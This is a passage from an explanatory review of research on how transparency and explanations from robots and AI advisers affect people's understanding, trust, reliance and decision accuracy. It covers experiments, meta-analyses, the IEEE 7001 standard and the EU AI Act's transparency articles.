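The gain in accuracy was about 0.9 standard deviations in both experiments, a large effect that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 for the video and 0.0013 for the live robot). Even so, people who saw the diagram averaged less than 60% of the available marks. One participant with a degree in science or engineering wondered whether the robot was mapping the area to throw something into a bucket. In the live experiment, 89% of those who saw the diagram said they understood what the robot was trying to do, so some probably overestimated their understanding.

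The diagram's labels also made the test easier. One drive is labelled "Detect Human", which is almost the answer to the question about the robot's task. The experiments therefore show that people can learn a robot's purpose from a labelled display without training, but not whether those people could predict the robot's next move or work with it more successfully.

A robot can also use speech instead of a visual display. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak as it selected each behaviour, for places where a screen is impractical. They found that this improved understanding about as much as the diagram did.

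*Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency* (Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and Vollmer, 2021) found that visual programming improved users' knowledge of how a robot's control system was organized, and that users with more of this knowledge were significantly better at getting the robot to do what they wanted. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people wrote prompts to give a robot household tasks, such as setting a table. They rated the system as more transparent when they could see and edit the robot's sequence of steps than when they could not see it (p = 0.026). This comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the plan from the effect of being able to change it. Some people used the sequence to find where the plan differed from what they had meant, and one reported using it to describe a step better.

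### Effects on accuracy, workload and decision time

Experiments on performance mostly use a task like the IMPACT operator's, in which software recommends a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. Researchers measure how often people accept correct advice (the hit rate) and how often they reject wrong advice (the correct rejection rate). Chen and colleagues hoped that transparent interfaces would raise both.

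In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students had to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and on conditions such as rain. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed only how heavily the adviser weighted each factor. For the other half, the display also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each factor, which conditions it had taken into account and how it had calculated the scores.

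The fuller display raised the hit rate by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. Participants also made correct decisions faster and reported a slightly lower workload, contrary to the prediction that more information would increase it. But the correct rejection rate did not change, which is surprising because the fuller display made the adviser's errors visible. If the adviser had not factored in the rain, for example, its chart had no rain symbol.

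If an adviser is right three times out of four, and people accept 8 more of every 100 correct recommendations while catching the same share of wrong ones, their overall accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. An organization that employs a person specifically to catch the machine's mistakes gains much less, because that person catches no more of them than before.

The same experiment tested whether showing the adviser's confidence helped. Half the participants saw whether the adviser was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. This had no overall effect on accuracy, speed or workload. But when the adviser was only somewhat confident, people rejected more of its wrong recommendations and also more of its correct ones.

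Transparency can also lead people to check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) let participants verify an adviser's recommendation with a calculator, which incurred a financial penalty. Greater transparency reduced this checking and removed the extra time people otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. It did not make decisions more accurate or change the workload. Loft and colleagues consider the reduced checking a benefit, which is reasonable if the display provides the same information as the calculator, but it would be a drawback if people checked less merely because the display looked thorough.

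In all these tasks the explanation came with a recommendation, so it is hard to tell what the information does alone. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) varied the two separately. Additional information sped up decisions and lowered workload, but it significantly improved accuracy only when participants also received a recommendation. Recommendations improved accuracy and speed, but made people worse at noticing when the system's information was wrong. Another experiment, *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. Transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline.

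The kind of information also matters. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a three-vehicle convoy with help from a software agent that suggested route changes. One version gave only the suggestion. A second added the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third also gave the age of the fog report. When participants had no other information about the alternative route, the reason made them less complacent (less likely to accept bad suggestions). Adding the report's age made them more complacent again and reduced their performance. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since an operator can't tell from a report's age whether the fog has cleared. In a second experiment, participants could see information about both routes, and the agent's reasoning made little difference to complacency.

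### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Researchers have tried several times to combine such experiments into a general answer, with different results.

Bhaskara reviewed five studies and concluded that showing an agent's reasoning generally improves performance but that adding further information can make it worse. In one of the five, by Mercado and colleagues, adding the agent's reasoning to a bare plan increased acceptance of correct advice by 11%, to 87%. Adding information about uncertainty as well raised it only to 89%. None of the studies that measured workload or response time found a clear effect on either. Only one of the five measured situation awareness, which transparency is supposed to improve. In that study, showing the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the benefit disappeared when the display also included uncertainty.

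A 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues, covering 17 experiments, was more positive. According to Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, the review found that transparency improved performance overall, though more transparency was not necessarily better. Some studies found no gain in accuracy, but none found a significant loss. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), members of the team behind SAT, went further in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reporting that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. The convoy experiments, which several of the same researchers carried out, did not show this consistent improvement.

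The other two syntheses are meta-analyses, which pool effect sizes across experiments. Short reports the results of one by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, published in 2023. Introducing or increasing transparency reduced errors by 0.99 standard deviations, a large effect. The reduction was 1.02 when the automation worked normally but only 0.44 when it failed and the person had to recover. This matches the 2024 vehicle experiment, where transparency helped people use good advice more than it helped them catch bad advice.

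Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi reached a much less favourable conclusion. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) identified 46 suitable experiments, of which 30 measured task performance and only 12 measured situation awareness. One of the resulting analyses, reported in Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and found no grounds for concluding that transparency improves task performance on average.

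| Synthesis | Studies | Method | Finding on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara | 5 | Narrative review | Reasoning helps, but extra detail can hurt |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Narrative review | Better overall, though not always with more detail |
| Sargent, Walters and Wickens | 81 | Meta-analysis | Large reduction in errors, smaller after a failure |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 | Meta-analysis | No dependable average gain |

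The syntheses disagree partly because they define transparency differently. Sargent and colleagues used a broad definition that includes explanations of how a system works, ratings of its own confidence, and the raw data behind its predictions. Rajabiyazdi argued that such different things are not comparable and sorted experiments by how many types of information the designers added. The ten-study analysis covers experiments that added one type to whatever the comparison group already had. The addition could be the agent's reasoning where the comparison group saw only a plan, or one more detail on an already full display. If the first addition usually helps most, as Mercado's figures suggest, mixing early and late additions will lower the average.

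Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis found no evidence of a general benefit, but that is not evidence that transparency has no effect. When effects vary widely between tasks, ten studies may be too few to distinguish a moderate average benefit from none. The analysis had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. This bias could also have inflated the large effect that Sargent and colleagues found.

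Researchers sometimes read the same experiment differently. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested transparency in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The report on the 2024 vehicle experiment lists it among studies that generally support a performance benefit. Rajabiyazdi cites it as an example of conflicting evidence, reporting that participants performed worst with more disclosure as the automation became more capable.

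Finally, the benefit may depend on how reliable the automation is. Short ran two experiments in which 208 and 163 people used an automated snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school. Some also saw the raw data behind the forecast. Seeing the data tended to help more when the forecast was right 70% of the time than when it was right 90% of the time. Averaging over many studies hides such differences, which matter more to a designer than the average does.

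The evidence supports giving an agent's main reasons along with its recommendation. This often helps people accept good advice, and in laboratory studies it has rarely slowed them down or increased their effort. The case is much weaker for adding more detail or for relying on transparency to catch the agent's errors. Most participants were novices with little else to do, whereas a working operator may have several screens to watch.

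### Transparency as a duty

A designer may have to provide transparency even if it doesn't improve performance. An accident investigator, for instance, needs to find out what a robot did even if its operator never looked at the display. The engineering standard IEEE 7001-2021 therefore sets separate requirements for five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each audience, it defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Rajabiyazdi and others presented the draft in a 2021 paper.

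For users, higher levels provide more capable forms of explanation. A household robot at level 1 comes with documentation of how it behaves, and at level 2 with interactive training material. At level 3, its owner can ask why it threw out the milk, and at level 4 she can ask what it would do if she left a carton on the counter. A level 5 robot explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to her needs. The standard is voluntary and doesn't require the top level in every case. A manufacturer or customer can use it to specify how much transparency a system needs for each audience, then check whether the system provides it.

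The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires some transparency. Its three most relevant articles apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans.

- Article 13 requires providers to design a system so that the organizations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks.
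- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- Article 86 gives rights to the people a decision affects. If an organization bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for an explanation. The organization must tell her what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

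Article 86 covers only certain listed uses, so the owner of the household robot could not use it to demand an explanation about the milk. It also does not entitle anyone to an explanation of a model's internal workings. A display cannot guarantee what Article 14 requires, because people in the vehicle experiments who could see the adviser's errors still accepted as many wrong recommendations as before.

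The Act originally set most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. Under the proposal, they would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and by 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The date for a particular system therefore depends on both the 2024 Act and the final text of the amending law.

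## Trust: helping people rely on an agent when they should

Explanations should help people accept an agent's decisions when they are right and overrule them when they are wrong. Many researchers build explanations into agents to increase users' trust, but more trust helps only if people trust an agent less than it deserves. If a household robot often misreads the dates on food, its owner should check its decisions, and an explanation that persuades her to stop checking does harm.

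### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an agent when something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the agent's advice or leaving it to act. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and circumstances affect whether the person acts on that intention. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that someone may also have to rely on a system she does not much trust.

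Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording decisions, and the two measures can give different results. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) found that an explanation at first changed how people behaved while supervising a robot, but the effect faded over repeated trials. The participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the nature of a task can also change reliance without changing reported trust.

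### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped.

Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the plane. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

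Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often forget to account for how rare faults are. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults and also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, 100,000 checks will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. An operator who hears ten false alarms for every true one may start ignoring them all. An explanation that includes the reading behind each alarm could let her dismiss the false ones individually.

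Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the agent is in a given situation. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's abilities overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them distrust, which can lead to disuse. In their terms, trust has low "resolution" if it barely changes between a good machine and a poor one, and low "specificity" if it applies to a whole system regardless of its separate functions or changing conditions.

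Explanations of single decisions can help most with the specificity of trust. If a robot reads 80% of food labels correctly and its owner believes it does, her trust is accurate on average, but she still doesn't know which carton to check. If the robot adds that one carton's label was smudged, she knows to check that one.

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds:

- **Performance** is what the machine does, including its record of reliability. The robot's owner might know that it judged 95 of the last 100 cartons correctly.
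- **Process** is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. The robot reads the printed date and cannot smell the milk.
- **Purpose** is why the designers built it, and whether the person is using it as they intended. The manufacturer meant the robot to clear out expired food, and never meant it to check for allergens.

An answer to "Why did you throw out the milk?" mostly gives people information about process, which they can use to draw inferences about the rest. An owner who knows that the robot depends on printed dates can predict that it will fail with a handwritten label, even if she has never seen it fail. Lee and See argue that trust with a single basis is fragile, so an owner who knows only the robot's good record may lose confidence at its first mistake. Giving people information about the machine is also consistent with evidence on what shapes trust. In *A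 Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), features of the automation had an average correlation of 0.41 with trust, compared with 0.16 for features of the person.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is the share of an agent's wrong recommendations that a person accepts. Under-reliance is the share of its right recommendations that the person rejects. Each equals 100% minus one of the two rates in the transparency experiments, so a person who correctly rejects 30% of wrong advice has an over-reliance of 70%.

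In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. A person's decision is sound if they accept a right recommendation or reject a wrong one.

| Explanation | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 14 | 90 | 5% | 70% | 82 |
| Merely persuasive | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
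| Informative | 76 | 4 | 80 | 5% | 20% | 92 |

Customers take the agent's advice most often when the explanation is persuasive, but this explanation also produces the worst result. A company that judged its explanations by acceptance would choose it over the informative one, which has the lowest acceptance but leads to 12 more good decisions than the persuasive one.

The general formula, for an agent that is right with probability *p*, is:

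sound decisions = *p* × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − over-reliance)

When *p* is 0.8, lowering over-reliance by 10 percentage points adds 2 sound decisions in every 100, but raising under-reliance by 10 points removes 8. An explanation that makes people more suspicious of every recommendation can therefore lower their accuracy even as it reduces over-reliance. The formula gives both errors the same weight, so such an explanation may still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a dangerous drug.

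Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of reliance, since a person may agree with an agent because she had already reached the same answer. Most experiments therefore ask for her own answer before showing her the advice, a design Raees and Papangelis found in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. However, the field has not settled on a common set of measures.

### Robots that explain their recommendations

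*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested explanations with a simulated scout robot. Participants searched eight buildings in a town, and the robot scanned each one first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the search had to start again.

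One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict, and others also heard its confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or what each sensor had picked up. The analysis covered 140 people, with 18 to 31 in each of the six conditions, and each person completed three missions.

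| Robot | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Reliable | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Reliable | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
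| Reliable | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

Both kinds of explanation made people better at choosing when to follow the robot. Participants made many more correct decisions, while the rise in how often they followed the robot was not statistically significant. The explanations also made people trust the faulty robot about as much as the reliable one, which would look like overtrust if judged by the trust ratings alone.

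Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%, which allows a rough estimate of the improvement. If that rate applied equally to each group with the faulty robot, the averages imply that over-reliance fell from about 57% without an explanation to 28% with confidence levels and 34% with sensor readings. Under-reliance fell from about 22% to 4% and 9%, respectively. This resembles the effect of the informative explanation in the invented example, and people also followed correct advice more often.

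The explanations worked because they varied with the robot's errors. When the broken camera's readings conflicted with the other sensors', the robot's confidence dropped, and a participant could learn to put on the gear whenever that confidence fell below, say, 75%. Someone who heard the sensor readings could notice that the microphone had picked up hostile voices while the camera had detected nothing. The reliable robot made no errors to catch, and explanations made no significant difference to any measure.

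Wang and colleagues were concerned that people who heard only a confidence level also felt they understood how the robot made its decisions. A percentage does not explain those decisions, and it would not help anyone work out that the camera was broken.

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, studied a real robot that had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps, partly by sensing the forces on its gripper. They divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched the robot open a bottle in one video and fail in another. One group saw only the videos. Each of the other groups also saw a live diagram of the robot's planned steps, a live picture of the forces, both, or a written summary at the end. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted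 each next action from a list of eight.

Showing people the diagram of steps raised trust compared with showing only the video, whether the diagram appeared alone (p = 0.027) or with the forces (p = 0.019). Showing the forces alone did not, although the robot needed its sense of force to open the more difficult bottles. The information most important to the robot's success was therefore not always what raised people's trust.

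The written summary improved predictions but had no significant effect on trust. Edmonds and colleagues treated accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, but this result is a reason to treat the two separately, because someone can learn from an explanation what a robot will do and still doubt that it will succeed. The experiment did not measure reliance, since the participants never had to decide whether to depend on the robot. A higher trust rating also does not show better calibration, because every group had seen the same success and the same failure.

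Designers can also warn people when their trust seems misplaced. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested such warnings in a task where people accepted or rejected advice about uncrewed vehicles. When participants' trust was inappropriate, the software prompted them to take their time and check the display carefully. These prompts did not improve decision accuracy, alone or combined with a more transparent display. The more transparent display did improve accuracy, and it raised trust, sped up decisions and lowered reported workload. Information about the particular recommendation evidently helped more than a general instruction to be careful.

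### When explanations reduce over-reliance

By the early 2020s, many experiments had found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or made it worse. One account was that people avoid mental effort and treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people instead weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking.

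In five studies, 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when the suggested exit was wrong.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but not measurably on small and medium ones. A maze that large is hard to solve alone, but checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is comparatively easy. When the AI gave the same route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. In an exploratory test, the line turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. Offering a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also lowered over-reliance.

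These results support the idea that an explanation helps when it makes errors easy to find, but they do not show that most real explanations can do this. Anyone can see a line pass through a wall, whereas a false sentence about a medical symptom looks much like a true one, and an unfaithful explanation may contain no visible error.

Explanations from language models show the difficulty of helping people rely on an agent when they should. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people saw difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. The answers came with supporting details, clickable sources, both, or neither. The details were reasons to believe the answer and did not necessarily describe how a model had reached it.

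Supporting details made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers, as the persuasive explanation does in the invented example. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted themselves. Readers can spot a contradiction, like a line through a wall, without already knowing the answer. Both details and sources made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

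A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain did not come from participants catching more errors, since they overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The transparency experiment with 131 students found the same pattern.

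Telling people how sure the agent is has helped in some studies but not in all. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an indication of the AI's certainty significantly improved the match between people's reliance and the AI's correctness, while written and visual explanations did not. The faulty scout robot's confidence levels also helped, but the student experiment found no overall benefit from showing an adviser's confidence. Showing confidence can improve reliance only if it is noticeably lower when the agent is wrong and people don't reject too much good advice along with the bad.

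Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) contrasts methods that help people understand a system with methods that get them to weigh the evidence themselves. One method of the second kind makes people wait before they see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, such measures led participants in an earlier experiment to accept less wrong advice, but also less right advice. The participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a developer who chose a design by user satisfaction could easily pick a worse one.

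Interventions for users of language models have had similar problems. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with three interventions. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some configurations, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after making poor decisions about whether to rely on the model.

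Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that various interventions improved appropriate reliance, five found that they reduced it and six found no explicit effect. Twenty of the studies used novices, who may not know enough to spot a bad reason. These counts don't account for the size of each study or effect, but with results this mixed, designers can't assume that adding an explanation will reliably help.

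### Empty explanations

If people respond to the presence of an explanation rather than its content, an explanation with no content should also raise trust. The idea comes from an experiment by psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library copying machine to let her go first. For a small request, 60% agreed when she gave no reason and 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush. When she said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine, 93% agreed.

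Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried this with a mock-up nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw real ones, which said that the app used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs and gave its certainty about a recommendation.

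| Result (out of 10 people) | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they understood the app after reading the empty explanations than after reading the real ones. Four people with empty explanations chose the salad. They said they wanted the best result for the mother and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes.

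The experiment was very small, all the participants had a background in information technology, and a disappointing lunch is a minor risk. Choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake, because the mother was willing to eat something she liked less if it made enough difference to her weight. The results suggest that empty explanations can change trust and choices, but the experiment did not measure over-reliance.

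Eiband and colleagues conclude that a study comparing an explanation with none cannot show whether the explanation's content or its mere presence caused the effect. Adding a group that receives empty explanations would separate the two. The bottle experiment had no such group, so some of the rise in trust might have come from the presence of a technical-looking display.

However, people do not accept every poor explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people explanations of an image classifier's decisions. When the explanations made little sense in human terms, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had seen it at work. The results may differ because the nutrition app's empty sentences gave people nothing to disagree with, whereas people can disagree with a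 strange reason for labelling an image. An accurate explanation of a system that works well but in an unfamiliar way could therefore lead to disuse.

### Following a faulty robot

People may also follow a robot when they have good reason not to. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide volunteers to a conference room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it performed badly on the way. According to Georgia Tech's account of the research, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot and in some cases steered it into the wrong room, where it circled twice.

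The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red lights, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot, since there was smoke in the hallway they had used earlier and the robot might have known a better way out. Because they were in a university building, they may also have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. Their behavior in smaller follow-up tests is harder to explain in these ways. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the safe way they had come in. In another, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter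 told the volunteers it had broken down, yet they followed it when the alarm sounded.

The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. In earlier simulations without realistic danger, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. In the mock fire, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Seeing or hearing about its earlier failure was not enough to change what they did.

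The evacuation robot did not explain its directions. Nayyar (2020) points out that explanations have increased trust in robots outside emergencies, so they might encourage evacuees to follow a guide robot. They might also slow people down, which is why human emergency staff learn to avoid conversation during an evacuation. Even a very short explanation would be risky if it mainly made people more compliant, because a faulty robot would then lead more of them towards the dark room.

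## Whether transparency produces trust

Eleven of the 62 papers in the 2019 review name both transparency and trust as motives, and many researchers expect transparency to produce trust. They expect that when an agent shows its reasoning, a person will understand it, become more confident in the agent as a result, and therefore use it. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of robots that share control with a human operator, makes nearly the same argument, that people need transparency to understand and trust a robot and will not delegate work to one they don't trust.

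Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, quote a dozen papers that assume explainability produces trust, and call this assumption the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis. It has some intuitive appeal, because a person who sees how an agent reached a decision has a reason to trust the agent if the method matches her idea of how to decide well.

Even a chain of fairly strong links can produce a weak overall effect. If each step influences only the next one and the relationships are linear, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations between successive steps. Three links with a correlation of 0.6 each would give a correlation of about 0.22 between showing the reasoning and using the agent.

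### Evidence for each link

There is good evidence that displaying how a robot makes decisions helps people understand it. The R5 robot's decision diagram, for example, clearly improved observers' understanding. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham and Theodorou, 2017) describes the opposite situation in an American hospital, where nursing staff kept wondering why the robots acted as they did and sometimes mistook correct behaviour for an error. But a display helps only people who can follow it, and Kästner and colleagues note that many explanation methods are too technical for laypeople. People can also feel that they understand when they have learned nothing, as with the nutrition app's empty explanations.

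In the experiment with the bottle-opening robot, a written summary helped people predict the robot's actions but did not significantly raise their trust. Kästner and colleagues cite one experiment in which too much information eroded trust and another in which explanations either had no effect on trust or reduced it.

Trust and reliance often differ, and not only with machines. The philosopher O'Neill observes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that people who tell pollsters they distrust the police still call them when trouble threatens. She adds that behaviour is poor evidence of trust when people have no alternative, so an employee who uses the company's scheduling software every day may not trust it. Winikoff reports that Kaptein and colleagues found explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, possibly because the explanations told them what they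 already knew.

### The average correlation between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies. They searched three databases for work published from 2017 to 2024, found 1,305 studies, and excluded those that did not report the necessary statistics. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. They call this "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak on the scale they cite, where a moderate correlation starts at 0.3.

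A correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust means that a straight-line relationship between them accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.038). The effect is larger than that figure can make it seem. In an experiment that gave explanations to half the participants, the same correlation would mean a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations. If trust scores followed a bell curve, a random person who received an explanation would report more trust than a random person who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

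The studies' results also varied, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences between studies instead of chance (the I² statistic). The true correlations had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.095 (a variance of 0.009). If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average, so a designer who adds an explanation to a particular system could see almost no gain in trust or about twice the average gain.

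In one study that Atf and Lewis describe, people in a Vienna neighbourhood used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation made little difference to them, and they trusted the tool largely because researchers had built it rather than a company seeking profit.

The meta-analysis is limited as evidence about agents. It mostly covers systems that classify or predict, such as neural networks and decision trees, and includes little generative AI. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, which do not show what people would do. Where participants rated both the explanations and their trust, existing trust in a system may also have led them to judge its explanations more kindly.

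The average also cannot show whether the systems deserved the extra trust. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports an experiment in which 15 people reviewed loan applications with AI advice. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. Participants were also more accepting of a deliberately flawed system, which was right only about 65% of the time, if they could follow or question its reasoning. Fifteen people in four groups are too few to establish either effect, but the example shows how a positive correlation between explanations and trust could include misplaced trust.

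### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff compared the explanations his algorithm generates for BDI agents with no explanation. He recruited participants online and received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 who gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 people in three groups of about 35.

All participants read about a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that assists search-and-rescue teams. Three short scenarios per system described a situation and what the system did. One group also read a full explanation, another read a contrastive explanation, and a third read no explanation. For example, when the robot took ingredients from the cupboard, the full explanation gave five reasons, including that the robot wanted to make pancakes and had not yet collected the ingredients. The contrastive explanation gave only one reason,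 that all the ingredients were at home.

After the third scenario for each system, participants completed a questionnaire about their trust in it, scored from 1 to 5.

| System | Median trust, contrastive | Median trust, full | Median trust, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

The table has two values for full explanations because the paper is inconsistent. One subsection gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, and the next swaps them. With either set of figures, full explanations had the lowest median for both systems. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone), but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation.

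After each scenario, participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less convinced that it had than people who read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. In the other, a drone with a low battery headed for a charging station after agreeing to guide a rescuer. Both actions were reasonable, so bad decisions do not explain the lower confidence.

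Near the end of the survey, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive version in the first two pancake scenarios and the full version in the spatula and charging scenarios. Full explanations had lowered confidence in those last two scenarios, so a designer who followed participants' preferences there would have made them less confident in the system.

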